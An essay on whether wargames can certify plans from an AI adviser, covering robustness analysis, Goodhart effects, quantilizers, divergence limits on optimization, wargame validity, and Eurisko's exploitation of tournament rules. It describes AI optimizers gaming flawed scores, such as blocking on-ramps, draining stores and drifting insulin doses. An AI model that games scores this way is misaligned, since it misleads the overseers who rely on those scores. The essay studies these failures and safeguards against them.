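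Orzack and Sober (1993) objected in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* that agreement among models is not evidence about the world. Weisberg (2005) sets out their argument in *Robustness Analysis*. If we know that at least one of the models is true, then anything they all imply is true. If we know that all of them are false, or don't know whether any is true, their agreement is no evidence. Every wargame is false in some respect, so on this view nine games that agree about a plan provide no evidence that it would work.

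In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) replied that a model can be partly true. He separated the core that all the models share from the parts that vary. The more widely those parts vary without changing the result, the more confident we can be that the result follows from the core. But this strongly supports the result only if we also have reason to believe the core is true.

Weisberg defends Levins along similar lines. He treats a robust theorem as a conditional claim that, other things being equal, a certain result follows if a certain structure is present. His main example is a pesticide that kills both predators and their prey. In the simplest model, the average ratio of predators to prey is rb/m, where r is the prey's growth rate, b is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring, and m is the predators' death rate. The pesticide lowers r and raises m, so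 the ratio falls and prey become relatively more common. The result still holds if the modeller limits how many prey the habitat can support or how much the predators can eat.

Weisberg accepts that agreement doesn't confirm such a theorem. Confidence in it comes from earlier evidence that equations of this kind can represent real populations. To apply the theorem to a particular case, a scientist still has to show that the structure is present and that nothing else interferes. In the island case, agreement among the nine games may support the claim that the plan would succeed if the blockade ended on the last turn, but it gives no reason to think the blockade will end then.

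Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, explains why agreement among models can seem persuasive. If several bathroom scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were all wrong in the same way. But this reasoning assumes that the scales share no fault and that the person's weight causes the readings. Models don't measure things in that way, since the outcome of a future blockade doesn't cause the scores in a wargame.

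In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, a forthcoming reply to a new challenge from McLoone, Orzack and Sober, Lehtinen argues that robustness can strengthen the link between a result and the models' core. Any support from real-world evidence is indirect, however, and need not make the result highly probable. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* similarly distinguishes a small gain in confidence from high confidence, which would require showing that the result is independent of every false assumption.

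Wargames with an AI adviser are a harder case than Levins's biological models. An adviser that picks the plan with the highest average score does something close to searching thousands of claims for the one that the models support most strongly, which Levins didn't do. Agreement among the games is therefore weaker evidence for the adviser's plan than for a plan the staff chose before anyone played.

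### When a shared feature does no harm

However, a shared feature need not be exploitable. Levins gives the example of a map, where the distances correspond to real distances but the colours are arbitrary. A map that shows every forest in purple is still a good guide to which town is nearer.

To choose a plan, a government only needs the games to rank the plans correctly. Suppose all nine games give each plan half its real value plus ten points. A worthless plan scores 10 and a perfect plan scores 60. The errors range from +10 to −40, so ε is 40 and the 2ε limit allows a regret of 80. But the actual regret is zero, because a better plan always gets a higher score. Some of the seven features may work like this. For example, weekly turns don't affect the choice if they inflate every plan's score by the same fraction.

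Defenders of varied games can add that a known flaw is often easy to fix. If the designers value the supplies left on the last turn by their usefulness in the following months, emptying the stores no longer raises the score. This works only for flaws that somebody has thought of. Unless the designers can check the scores against something outside the games, they can't tell from the scores which flaws they have missed. Experiments would have to show whether real systems find such flaws.

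Whether a feature is harmless also depends on which plans the adviser can propose. Suppose all nine games round the losses in each convoy to the nearest whole ship. With a few large convoys, rounding changes each convoy's losses by at most half a ship and will rarely change which plan wins. But if a plan sends a hundred tiny convoys, each with an expected loss of 0.4 ships, every game records zero losses, while a real blockade would sink about forty ships.

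## The case that the bound must come from limiting the adviser's search

Even on the hopeful view's assumptions, the bound on overstatement grows with √(ln K), where K is the number of plans the adviser tries. If the adviser may try enough plans, the bound will exceed any level a government might set. The size and correlation of the games' errors determine only how fast the bound grows, so better games slow the growth but don't stop it. On a third view, only a limit on the search itself can do that.

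Nobody seems to have made this case for wargames, so it has to be assembled from the theory of artificial agents and work on training language models. Its main attraction is that some limits on search hold even if nobody knows what error the games share.

### Drawing from the top one per cent

The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a method called quantilization, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It starts from a trusted base distribution, meaning a source of plans from which the government would accept a random draw, such as its own staff officers. The games score the plans. The adviser then draws at random from the best-scoring fraction q, choosing each plan in proportion to how often the source produces it. (This q is a plain number and has nothing to do with the real value q(a).)

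Taylor proved that the expected cost of relying on such an adviser is at most 1/q times the expected cost of relying on the source. The adviser discards all plans outside the source's top fraction q and scales up the remaining probabilities by 1/q. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the average of any cost that is never negative can't grow by more than that factor. The bound holds for any such cost, including harms that no game measures.

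If one staff plan in 10,000 leads to disaster, an adviser with q = 0.01 chooses a disastrous plan at most once in 100 times. This limit holds even if every disastrous plan gets top marks in all nine games. An adviser that took the highest-scoring plan would then choose a disastrous one every time.

In the earlier example of 1,000 equally likely plans, the games misjudged only the plan that empties the stores, which they scored 80 points too high. If that plan has the top score, picking the winner overstates the result by 80 points. Picking at random from the ten highest-scoring plans reduces the expected overstatement to eight. *Embedded Agency* compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple.

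A cap on K gives the same guarantee if the adviser draws its K plans independently from the trusted source. The adviser can choose a plan only if it is among the K draws, so the plan's chance of being chosen is at most K times its chance of coming up in a single draw. If one plan in 10,000 from the source is disastrous, the chance of drawing at least one disastrous plan is about 1 per cent with 100 draws and 63 per cent with 10,000. With a million draws it is practically certain.

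Limiting the adviser's search lowers the game score moderately. If scores follow a bell curve, a plan from the top 1 per cent scores on average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.9 for the best of 10,000 plans.

### Twenty ordinary weeks

MIRI's summary warns that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The same problem arises on the island, where each week the adviser issues an order from the better-scoring half of those staff officers would write, a cautious q of 0.5. Half of all ordinary orders draw the stores down a little, and those orders score better because they put fewer ships at risk. Officers choosing independently each week would draw down the stores for twenty weeks in a row about once in a million campaigns. The adviser does so in every campaign, although no single order looks unusual.

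Drawing whole campaigns instead of single orders from the better half restores the guarantee, so the chance of that run is at most two in a million. But the adviser then has to commit in advance to twenty weeks of orders, or at least to rules for responding to whatever the blockading fleet does.

### Why the usual limit can fail

Developers of language models usually limit search with the penalty described earlier, which discourages a model from moving away from a reference model. They measure the distance by KL divergence:

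KL = Σ P(a) ln[P(a)/P₀(a)]

P(a) is the adviser's probability of choosing plan *a*, and P₀(a) is the reference's. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the χ² (chi-squared) divergence instead, which averages the ratios themselves, not their logarithms:

χ² = Σ P(a)[P(a)/P₀(a)] − 1

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes each plan in its top group 100 times as likely, so its KL divergence is ln 100, or 4.6, and its χ² divergence is 99. Another adviser could use up the same allowance on disastrous plans alone. If the reference chooses those once in 10,000 times, the three limits allow very different results:

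| Limit on the adviser | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| No plan more than 100 times as likely | 1% |
| χ² divergence of at most 99 | 10% |
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 | 57% |

KL is the most permissive because the logarithm grows slowly. Making a rare plan 10,000 times as likely adds only twice as much to KL per choice of that plan as making it 100 times as likely.

A KL limit may give no protection if errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the reference's errors exceed x points with probability 1/x². An adviser that raises the chance of an error above 1,000 points from one in a million to one in a hundred adds more than ten points to the average error, at a KL divergence of 0.08. Raising the chance of an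 error above a million points from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 also adds more than ten points, but at a KL divergence of only 0.00015. By favouring still larger and rarer errors, the adviser can achieve any gain in score with as little divergence as it likes. If the chance of exceeding x were e⁻ˣ, a light tail, either change would require a KL divergence of about 10.

The proof shows that such advisers exist within the limit, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also point out that a bounded score rules out this failure, so games scored from 0 to 100 avoid it. But if real losses are heavy-tailed, a bounded score can't show how large the worst ones are. When the island's surrender already scores 0, a nuclear war can't score lower, so the score gives the adviser no reason to prefer surrender to nuclear war.

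Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that more optimization helps, either. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the KL penalty raises real value without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of real value, and real value is itself light-tailed and has no ceiling. They also found mostly bell-shaped distributions in the scores of two reward models. Yet heavy optimization lowered real quality in earlier experiments with reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because error and real value depend on each other.

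One of their examples shows how much independence matters. The real values of plans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The games score excellent and terrible plans perfectly, but they add a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of plans within one standard deviation of the average. The errors average zero at every level of merit. Even so, as the adviser selects for higher and higher scores, the real value of its plans falls back to the average, because lucky mediocre plans vastly outnumber plans that deserve such scores. The dependence is more direct in the empty-stores plan, where the same decision raises the score and ruins the island.

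*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and distinguishes different strengths of the effect. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, describe three regimes, which depend mainly on whether error or real value has the thicker tail:

- In the benign regime, real value has the thicker tail, and harder selection keeps helping.
- In the weak regime, the correlation between score and real value fades to zero among the top-scoring options, so further search is useless.
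- In the strong regime, the correlation turns negative and further search does harm.

The proofs cover particular families of distributions. Maier and colleagues argue that the strong regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI and that nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand. They conclude that developers need a principled way to limit optimization, such as stopping training early. But if the breaking point could be at 100 plans or 100,000, nobody knows whether a cap of 1,000 is low enough. The quantilizer avoids this problem because its guarantee compares the adviser with the source of plans and doesn't depend on a breaking point.

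### What a known correlation would guarantee

The guarantee for a quantilizer limits harm but doesn't promise any improvement over the staff. Laidlaw and colleagues try to supply one. They start from r, the correlation between score and real value among the base's choices, and prove that

real gain ≥ (1/r)[score gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

where both gains are averages relative to the base, in standard deviations. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every pattern of real values that has correlation r with the scores and work out the worst one. Their limit is slightly better:

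real gain ≥ r × score gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (score gain)²)

For a quantilizer with bell-curve scores and r = 0.9, the two formulas give:

| Adviser draws from | Score gain | Guaranteed real gain (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Guaranteed real gain (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best half | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Best fifth | 1.40 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Best twentieth | 2.06 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Best hundredth | 2.67 | −1.86 | −1.78 |

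Of these four, drawing from the best fifth guarantees the largest gain. Drawing from the best hundredth might well do better in practice, but in the worst case it leads to a serious loss. It would gain 2.40 if scores and real values together followed a bell curve. A correlation of 0.9 would be remarkably high for a wargame. At r = 0.5, even drawing from the best half does not guarantee a gain.

Both formulas apply only to advisers that never do anything the base would never do. For other advisers, as Liu and colleagues note, the worst-case real value can be arbitrarily bad. The formulas also require r, which nobody can estimate from the game scores, for the same reason that nobody can detect a shared error from them. To estimate it, the government would need the real values of a sample of staff plans.

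For advice given week by week, Laidlaw and colleagues measure divergence over the situations the adviser brings about as well as over its choices. Measuring choices alone could miss the harm in their simulated diabetes patient, where a controller gave slightly less insulin than usual at each step. Its choices stayed close to the base, but over time it took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The twenty weeks of slightly smaller reserves follow the same pattern.

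They tested the limits on several tasks in which they knew the true objective but trained on a flawed one. The traffic controller's score was average speed, which it raised by blocking the motorway's on-ramps. The pandemic planner's score left out the political cost of some decisions, and the insulin controller's gave priority to saving money. For the chatbot, a large reward model stood in for the truth and a smaller one supplied the score. Higher numbers are better:

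| True result | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL limit on choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² limit on situations and choices | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| Trained on the true objective | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run |

(For a chatbot that gives a single answer, limiting choices and limiting situations come to the same thing.)

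In every case, unlimited search did much worse than the base, and search under the χ² limit did better than the base. This is probably the best experimental support for the third view. However, the figures are for the penalty strength that worked best, which a government couldn't identify without seeing real results.

### How much would the games have to convey?

Another argument for limiting the adviser's search is that no affordable set of games could describe what the government wants well enough to make unlimited search safe. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a fixed objective based only on outcomes. They count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between what the agent achieves by pursuing an arbitrary objective and what it achieves by acting without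 information. For example, an untrained robot falls over and does little damage, while an extremely capable robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world.

To keep the average result at s or better, the objective must contain at least this many bits of information about the designer's real preferences:

(1/p) × [s log₂(s/u) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − u))]

Here u is the average result of pursuing the best arbitrary objective, plus half its standard deviation. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a fully informed agent could bring it about, and p is the highest of these chances. The bracket reflects the work of identifying one safe outcome. The factor 1/p arises because that outcome may be out of reach, so the designer in effect has to supply a long list of alternatives.

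With s = 0.5, u = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the formula requires about 2.3 million bits. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries at most 6.7 bits, so the designers would have to give at least 350,000 scores to convey their preferences. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic requirements to be far higher, because describing even one outcome of a complex task might take terabytes.

But the theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are unrelated, so learning that the government is pleased with thirty days of food would reveal nothing about how it values thirty-one. In a second theorem, outcomes fall into groups, with equal values inside each group and unrelated values between groups. If the groups are broad enough that p rises to one in ten, the requirement drops to 23 bits, which four scores could carry.

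Marklund and colleagues doubt that grouping helps this much. They consider a case in which the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, so a group is no easier to reach than a single outcome. That assumption seems wrong for the island. It could end up fed, with ships to spare, in many different ways, and a blockade that rules out one of them seldom rules out all the rest. The theorem makes it plausible that some objectives are too complicated to specify safely, but it doesn't show that supplying an island is one of them.

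They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. For any amount of information above zero, there is an objective containing that much information and a level of optimization pressure at which the agent does better than one with no information. The proof requires only that some equally promising uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. So limited search can beat no search, but the theorem doesn't show that the government's own nine games would supply such an objective, or how to find the right pressure. Beating an uninformed agent is also a low standard for an adviser that is supposed to improve on professional staff.

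### Counting the search

A cap on search works only if someone can count how much the adviser has searched. An adviser that has played ten million games in training and then submits one plan has a recorded K of one, although its training may have taught it to write plans that exploit the games.

KL divergence from the model before training might serve as a substitute count, but the same divergence can correspond to very different gains in score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest score any method could reach at a given divergence and compared four methods with it. Picking the best of N answers came close to the maximum, while three common training methods fell well short. And if the original model had already read the rule books, the divergence would not measure what the model learned from them.

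Clients also search when they choose among advisers. If a government tries 20 advisers and each submits the best of 100 plans, the winner is the best of 2,000. If each vendor had also tested 50 versions of its adviser on similar games and kept the one with the best plan, the winner would be the best of 100,000. No single participant would have broken a cap of 100 plans, and the vendors have a commercial reason not to report their failures.

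How much it matters if the government miscounts the plans an adviser searched depends on which guarantee it relies on. When errors are light-tailed, going from 100 plans to 100,000 raises the limit on expected overstatement by only 58 per cent. But the same increase weakens the guarantee against hidden disasters a thousandfold. If one plan in 10,000 is disastrous, the limit on that risk rises from 1 per cent to 1,000 per cent, so it no longer rules anything out.

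### Whose plans count as ordinary

*Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions come from, which has no good answer for rare wars. There have been too few modern blockades to supply a population of plans. Staff officers could write some, but hardly the thousands needed to sample finely from the top 1 per cent. A language model could imitate the officers, but then the guarantee depends on how closely it matches them in the rarest cases. If the officers write a disastrous plan once in 10,000 times and the model does so once in 1,000 times, the limit on the chance of a disastrous plan at q = 0.01 rises from 1 to 10 per cent.

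No one could confirm the officers' own rate either. To be 95 per cent confident that at most one plan in 10,000 is disastrous, the government would need about 30,000 randomly chosen plans with known real results and no disasters among them. Ordinary war plans may well be much worse than that. If one in 20 ends in disaster, the calculation for q = 0.01 gives a limit of 500 per cent, which is meaningless. Wartime decisions also often turn out either very well or very badly, and MIRI's summary says that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have such extreme results.

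### The plans nobody would have written

A limit on how much more likely a plan can become applies to brilliant plans as well as disastrous ones. If officers would think of the best way to break the blockade once in a billion attempts, an adviser with q = 0.01 will recommend it at most once in ten million. Finding such plans is a large part of why people consult an AI system. A limit can also prevent much of the possible improvement. In the pandemic experiment, the planner with the χ² limit scored −11.17, barely better than the base, while a planner trained on the true objective reached −2.65.

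*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a survey of safety methods, rejects general limits on the amount of optimization because they would probably reduce performance greatly and might not add enough safety to justify the loss. The survey is more favourable to shortening the horizon over which training rewards an agent. Training would then reward an adviser for each week's order according to whether officers approved of it at the time, and not for the final score, so the adviser would have no incentive to build up a trick over twenty weeks. The officers would have to judge whether an order leaves enough food for later, because a short horizon without their judgement would only encourage the adviser to empty the stores sooner. They would also have to recognise a good plan that they could not have written.

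## The case that wargames cannot certify advice at all

Proofs about overstatement and regret assume that a game score estimates a plan's real value, and they bound the error in that estimate. Many wargamers reject that assumption. They play games to learn how commanders decide and where a problem is hard. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, writes that good designers treat a game as an expensive, one-time research project, and that its ending may mean less than the play before it. On this view, limiting inflated scores is the wrong goal, because wargamers never meant the final result as a measurement.

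### What a game can show

Rubel (2006), who chaired the wargaming department at the Naval War College, makes the argument at length in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*. He calls the knowledge that games produce "indicative", meaning that a game can point to possibilities and to likely links between cause and effect, but someone still has to judge whether they would hold in a real war. An engineer can trust the calculations for a bridge because the formulas, measurements and materials are well understood, but a wargame designer may leave out something important without knowing that it matters.

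Perla, whose definition of a wargame the Naval War College uses, reaches a similar practical conclusion. According to *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), he and his colleague McGrady hold that games are most valuable when combined with analysis, exercises, history and real experience.

Rubel trusts results least when umpires are free to decide outcomes themselves. The umpires may start from the situation the sponsor wants to study next, then choose losses that would produce it. If the sponsor of an island game wants to study rationing in week ten, the umpires will sink enough convoys to cause a shortage by then, so the convoy plan's score partly reflects the sponsor's timetable. Players can still find defects in a plan this way, but Rubel says nobody can use such a game to see "who would win".

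He accepts that results can mean more in games with rigid rules. If the rules and loss tables represent reality well, he treats the outcome as artificial military history, and analysts can look for its causes. But Afrin and Shihab's proof about shared errors shows that a government can't confirm from the scores that the rules and tables are realistic.

Rubel also objects to counting results across games, which is what averaging does. A large military organisation once gave a finding more weight the more often it recurred, but it was mostly recording the comments of senior experts, and the same experts repeated themselves from game to game. In his hypothetical example, a type of ship is sunk in two games for different reasons. In one, the umpires were testing the ship's defences. In the other, they sank ships to see how the staff would handle the reports.

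Nine island games that share a purpose and a scoring scale would avoid that objection, but they would still face another of Rubel's, which is that players do things in games that they would never do in a war, and umpires seldom record when this happens. In Cold War games, players often lost amphibious groups by leaving them in exposed positions. Rubel attributes this partly to players having no "tomorrow" to provide for after the last move. Human players therefore drifted towards something like the empty-stores plan without any large search.

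### The umpire as the dominant player

Downes-Martin traces the unreliability of adjudication on novel problems to two mistakes by designers. The first is assuming that adjudicators are impartial controllers, when they are the dominant players. The second is making the players' decisions the game's main output. Epstein reports that Downes-Martin proposes studying adjudicators' behaviour as analysts study players', and keeping the reasoning behind decisions as the more valuable output.

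Epstein's experiment with AI judges supports the first point. The players' moves followed a fixed script and the dice rolls stayed the same, so only the adjudicator could change an outcome. A panel of four judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes. The reversals mostly cancelled out, so the total number of successes changed by only eight. An adviser's average score could likewise look steady while many of the events behind it changed. One of the exercise's published findings depended on 15 rulings, and how often it appeared changed every time a judge ruled again on the same moves. The experiment can't show which rulings were right, and scripted players don't react to a ruling as real ones would.

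Weuve and colleagues describe a related fault, the "hand wave", in which events break the rules of the game because the umpires have lost track of their own assumptions. They propose writing down the main assumptions behind each ruling. This record would help a reader find out why a convoy got through in the game, but it wouldn't establish that the convoy would get through in a war.

### Games that only look valid

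*Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) reports the work of a group convened by the Military Operations Research Society, a professional body for defence analysts. The group started from the idea that the opposite of a valid, useful game is one that "appears valid and deceives the decision maker". Half its members then worked out how to build such a game deliberately. Their methods included choosing an unsuitable number of turns, leaving out rival options, putting a concept's advocates on the adjudication team and dropping awkward episodes from the report.

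The group also found in wargaming three warning signs drawn from research on scientific fraud: the people involved think they already know the answer, they are under career pressure, and nobody expects to reproduce an individual experiment exactly. A company selling an AI adviser would add a commercial motive.

Its remedies include independent reviewers, outside monitors during play, and tests of how far doubtful assumptions affect the result. These are good defences against dishonesty, but they do less against an honest mistake that everyone shares. The group's working definition of validity, which the group itself calls insufficient, shows why. Its criteria are that the objectives suit a game and drive its design, the participants played the game as designed, the reporting is honest and complete, and the sponsor accepts the game as valid. Nine games that all score the empty-stores plan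 at 90 could meet every criterion.

### Sunken ships that return to play

Umpires sometimes overturn a result, for reasons that depend on what they think the game is for. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese officers gamed their own plan. A dice roll let American bombers sink a Japanese carrier, and the umpires returned it to play. Historians have treated the reversal as a sign of arrogance. Rubel defends the umpires because bombers attacking in level flight had rarely hit ships and the roll was highly improbable.

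He finds a worse failure elsewhere in the same game. Someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet while it was raiding Midway. The planners neither changed the plan nor ordered a wider search. American carriers did ambush the fleet in the real battle. A score of the game would have included the lucky hit but not the question about an ambush.

Millennium Challenge 2002 led to a much longer dispute. US Joint Forces Command ran it that summer, combining computer simulation with live manoeuvres by thousands of troops. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, the enemy side. He used motorcycle couriers so that Blue, the American side, couldn't intercept his orders, and he struck first with missiles and small boats. The simulated attack sank sixteen ships, including an aircraft carrier. The controllers restored the fleet and continued the exercise.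 By Van Riper's account, they also made Red switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them, and forbade Red to shoot at aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. He gave up his command partway through.

The command's defenders said the event was an experiment with new concepts and a training opportunity, and that ending it on the first day would have left the troops idle for nearly two weeks. Van Riper replied that the command had promised a free contest that Red could win, and that forces might rely on concepts nobody had properly tested.

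Refloating the ships was reasonable if the aim was to give the troops something to do. But once the controllers had restricted Red, Blue's later success was little evidence of whether its concepts would work against an unrestricted opponent. Red's opening attack was more informative because it showed a way to lose that naval officers could then examine, though it didn't prove that a real fleet would be sunk.

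### When a language model plays and rules

Matlin applies this scepticism to games with language models, where a model's words can determine both what a player attempts and what happens next. The paper argues that no such game should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. Such a case is a structured argument, backed by evidence and open to checking by others, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Matlin holds that ordinary benchmarks can't establish safety here, and that wargames are not safety cases either.

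The paper names five ways in which such games fail. On the island, they might look like this:

- Decision laundering: a ministry that has already chosen convoys runs a game and cites the result as its reason.
- Adjudication opacity: nobody can find out why the model let a convoy through.
- Role collapse: the model playing the blockader starts to reason like a helpful assistant and eases the blockade.
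- Escalation through adjudication: the umpire model turns a warning shot into a sinking, and the players respond to a war that neither side had started.
- Failure of strategic imagination: no simulated player thinks of cutting the undersea power cable.

More games could help with the last of these if a different model identified the cable. But they would also make decision laundering easier, since a ministry could pick the most convenient result.

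Requiring a safety case could amount to a ban on AI strategic advice if neither benchmarks nor games can supply the evidence, because a government preparing for a rare kind of war may have little else to offer.

Panda and Reddie (2026) are sceptical for a different reason. Their War on the Rocks essay, *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, objects to treating wargaming as optimization. They regard wargaming as a way to study how people think under strategic conditions, and they expect games played only by language models to reveal little about a nuclear conflict under human control. They accept that such games can help researchers study the models themselves. A government testing an AI adviser wants that kind of knowledge, so their objection counts more against using a game to judge the adviser's plan than against using it to examine the adviser.

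### Sponsors do treat results as support

Sponsors sometimes expect more from wargames than designers claim for them, and a sponsor who asks for a test will probably treat the result as conclusive. Rubel (2014), in *Wargaming for Innovation*, quotes a memo in which US Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel said that a renewed wargaming effort would "develop and test alternative ways of achieving our strategic objectives".

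In the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, for example, the scenario put Blue on the brink of war and rewarded fast decisions. A small group of experts played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed them to decide quickly. Blue struck first and won a crushing victory, and the official report warmly endorsed fast, networked command. Rubel, who watched the game, thought the simulated leadership was too unrealistic for the game to support this judgement. Real leaders might have taken days to authorise the strike.

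Inflated scores therefore matter whatever the designers intended. If a minister picks the empty-stores plan because it scored better in the games, the island runs out of food even if the report's first page warns against relying on the result.

A ministry that refuses to certify plans must still choose one. If it has a thousand proposals, it will rank them somehow, and an informal ranking by officers who remember which plan "did well" is still selection by game results, though harder to analyse. The sceptics are right that a bound on overstatement wouldn't certify a plan on its own, because someone must also show that the bound's assumptions hold. But that is a reason to examine the assumptions, and a government that keeps using games would still benefit from a valid bound.

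### Rejecting plans

Wargamers who won't certify a plan will often help reject one. Cardona, a Military Operations Research Society group member who ran games for the US European Command, writes in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* that games should identify shortfalls, risks and topics for further study, not justify what people already believed.

To show that a plan can fail, the staff need only one believable course of events. For example, if Red's player blocks the island's only deep harbour by sinking a freighter in the channel, engineers can check the channel's width and how long it would take to clear. To show that the plan will work, the staff would have to rule out every move that could make it fail, including those that no player thought of.

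A rejection can still be wrong. For example, it would be a mistake to reject the fast blockade runners because game seven's faulty rule sank them. The staff should therefore reject a plan for a reason they have checked outside the game, not for a low score.

Rejecting plans that fail in wargames can also improve the odds that a remaining plan is sound without certifying any of them. Suppose an adviser submits 10,000 plans, of which 100 are sound, 9,890 have flaws that the games reveal and 10 have a flaw that no game reveals. If the staff reject every plan with a revealed flaw, 110 remain, and the share of bad plans falls from 99 per cent to 9 per cent. But the share with the hidden flaw rises from 0.1 per cent to 9 per cent. If the staff then choose the remaining plan with the highest score, they may well pick one of those ten.

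The benefit also shrinks if the adviser learns from each rejection. An adviser that keeps revising a plan until no player can break it is optimizing again, this time to avoid the players' objections. It may end up with a better plan, or with one whose remaining flaw nobody in the games can detect.

### Asking for the reasons

People can also use a game to draw out an adviser's reasoning and judge it themselves. Rubel points out that in games that study command, the battles are simulated but the staff really do send messages and make decisions, so researchers can treat what they observe of that work as experimental data. Likewise, an AI adviser in a wargame faces a simulated blockade but really does produce advice. Its game score may reveal little about a real blockade, but researchers can learn from its answers how it handles a lost convoy or a false report, provided it behaves the same way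 outside games.

Asking for the reasons behind advice can reveal problems that a wargame score does not show. Without running a tenth game, an officer who asks why the convoys can wait may learn that the plan depends on food lasting until week 20, and will then ask what happens in week 21.

This works less well when the plan is too complicated for the officers to follow, and the reasons an adviser gives may not be the ones that produced the plan. A government can also end up selecting for persuasiveness if it tries twenty advisers and keeps the one whose reasoning most impresses its officers. The officers' questions will not expose an error that they all share, just as nine games will not expose an error common to all nine.

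## What happened when strong optimizers met human-built war games

If designers change a game's rules, a plan that exploited the old rules may stop working. The case for varied games depends on this. A few episodes between 1981 and 2026 provide some evidence. In each, a program with a large capacity for search, or a capable language model, played a war game that people had built. The evidence is indirect because almost none of the organisers meant to test a safeguard.

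### Eurisko's first fleet

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built the program Eurisko to discover new concepts and rules of thumb by experiment. In 1981 he entered it in a national tournament of Trillion Credit Squadron, a space naval war game based on the science fiction game Traveller. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet. Lenat explains in *EURISKO*, his 1983 account of the program, that tactics mattered little and fleet design decided most battles. With up to 100 ships, about 50 choices per ship and about ten values for each choice, nobody could try every fleet. The game's designers had run their own computer model, which convinced them that about twenty huge ships were best, and most entrants brought something similar.

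Lenat typed in 146 concepts that described the game and gave Eurisko a starting fleet of twenty large ships. The program altered the fleet, simulated a battle between versions, and turned the differences between winner and loser into design rules that guided the next changes. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that it ran about 10,000 battles. Each morning Lenat threw out rules that looked wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 per cent, though he says the program came up with all the innovative designs.

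The final fleet had 96 ships. Seventy-five were of a single type, slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles instead of one enormous gun. Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), a wargamer's blog that lists the whole fleet, identifies them as hollowed-out asteroids, which were cheap to build under the rules. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost about five. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the enemy one. Most opponents resigned early, and Eurisko won all six rounds.

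Several of its tricks relied on details of the rule book:

- A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm.
- Most ships carried a single laser, which was useless in combat but absorbed damage.
- A tiny, agile ship was practically impossible to hit. The rest of the fleet could withdraw behind it, make repairs and return, as often as necessary. The opponent in the final surrendered after Lenat pointed this out.
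- Fighters carried just enough equipment to reach the battle without a carrier, then dropped it.
- Warships doubled as the fuel tenders that had to stay in the rear, and swapped places with damaged ships at the front.

These are mostly quirks of one game. The trick with the unhittable ship depended on the game having no last turn, and most professional wargames have one. But the organisers also restored the winner's fleet to full strength after each battle, so a winner that lost half its ships was no weaker in the next battle. Nearly all wargames have a similar feature, because their players lose nothing real. Lenat doesn't estimate how much restoring the ships helped his fleet.

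### New rules and a second win

For 1982 the organisers banned the repair of damaged ships and the use of self-transporting fighters, and slowed the exchange between front and rear. The final rules made many of Eurisko's best designs illegal or useless. Lenat told Johnson that they came out only a week or so before the tournament.

Eurisko's more general rules of thumb still worked, such as choosing a value close to, but not at, the most extreme one allowed. It soon produced a fleet almost the reverse of the first, with very fast ships and no armour. It won again, and the opponent in the final again resigned without firing.

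Lenat (1983) reports in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* that the changes also created more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself because a crippled ship would have reduced the whole fleet's agility.

Lenat still intended to compete in 1983, although he expected further rule changes that year to force a complete redesign. In 1984 he told Johnson that the organisers had said they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won. He stayed away, so nobody knows whether Eurisko would have done well under a third set of rules.

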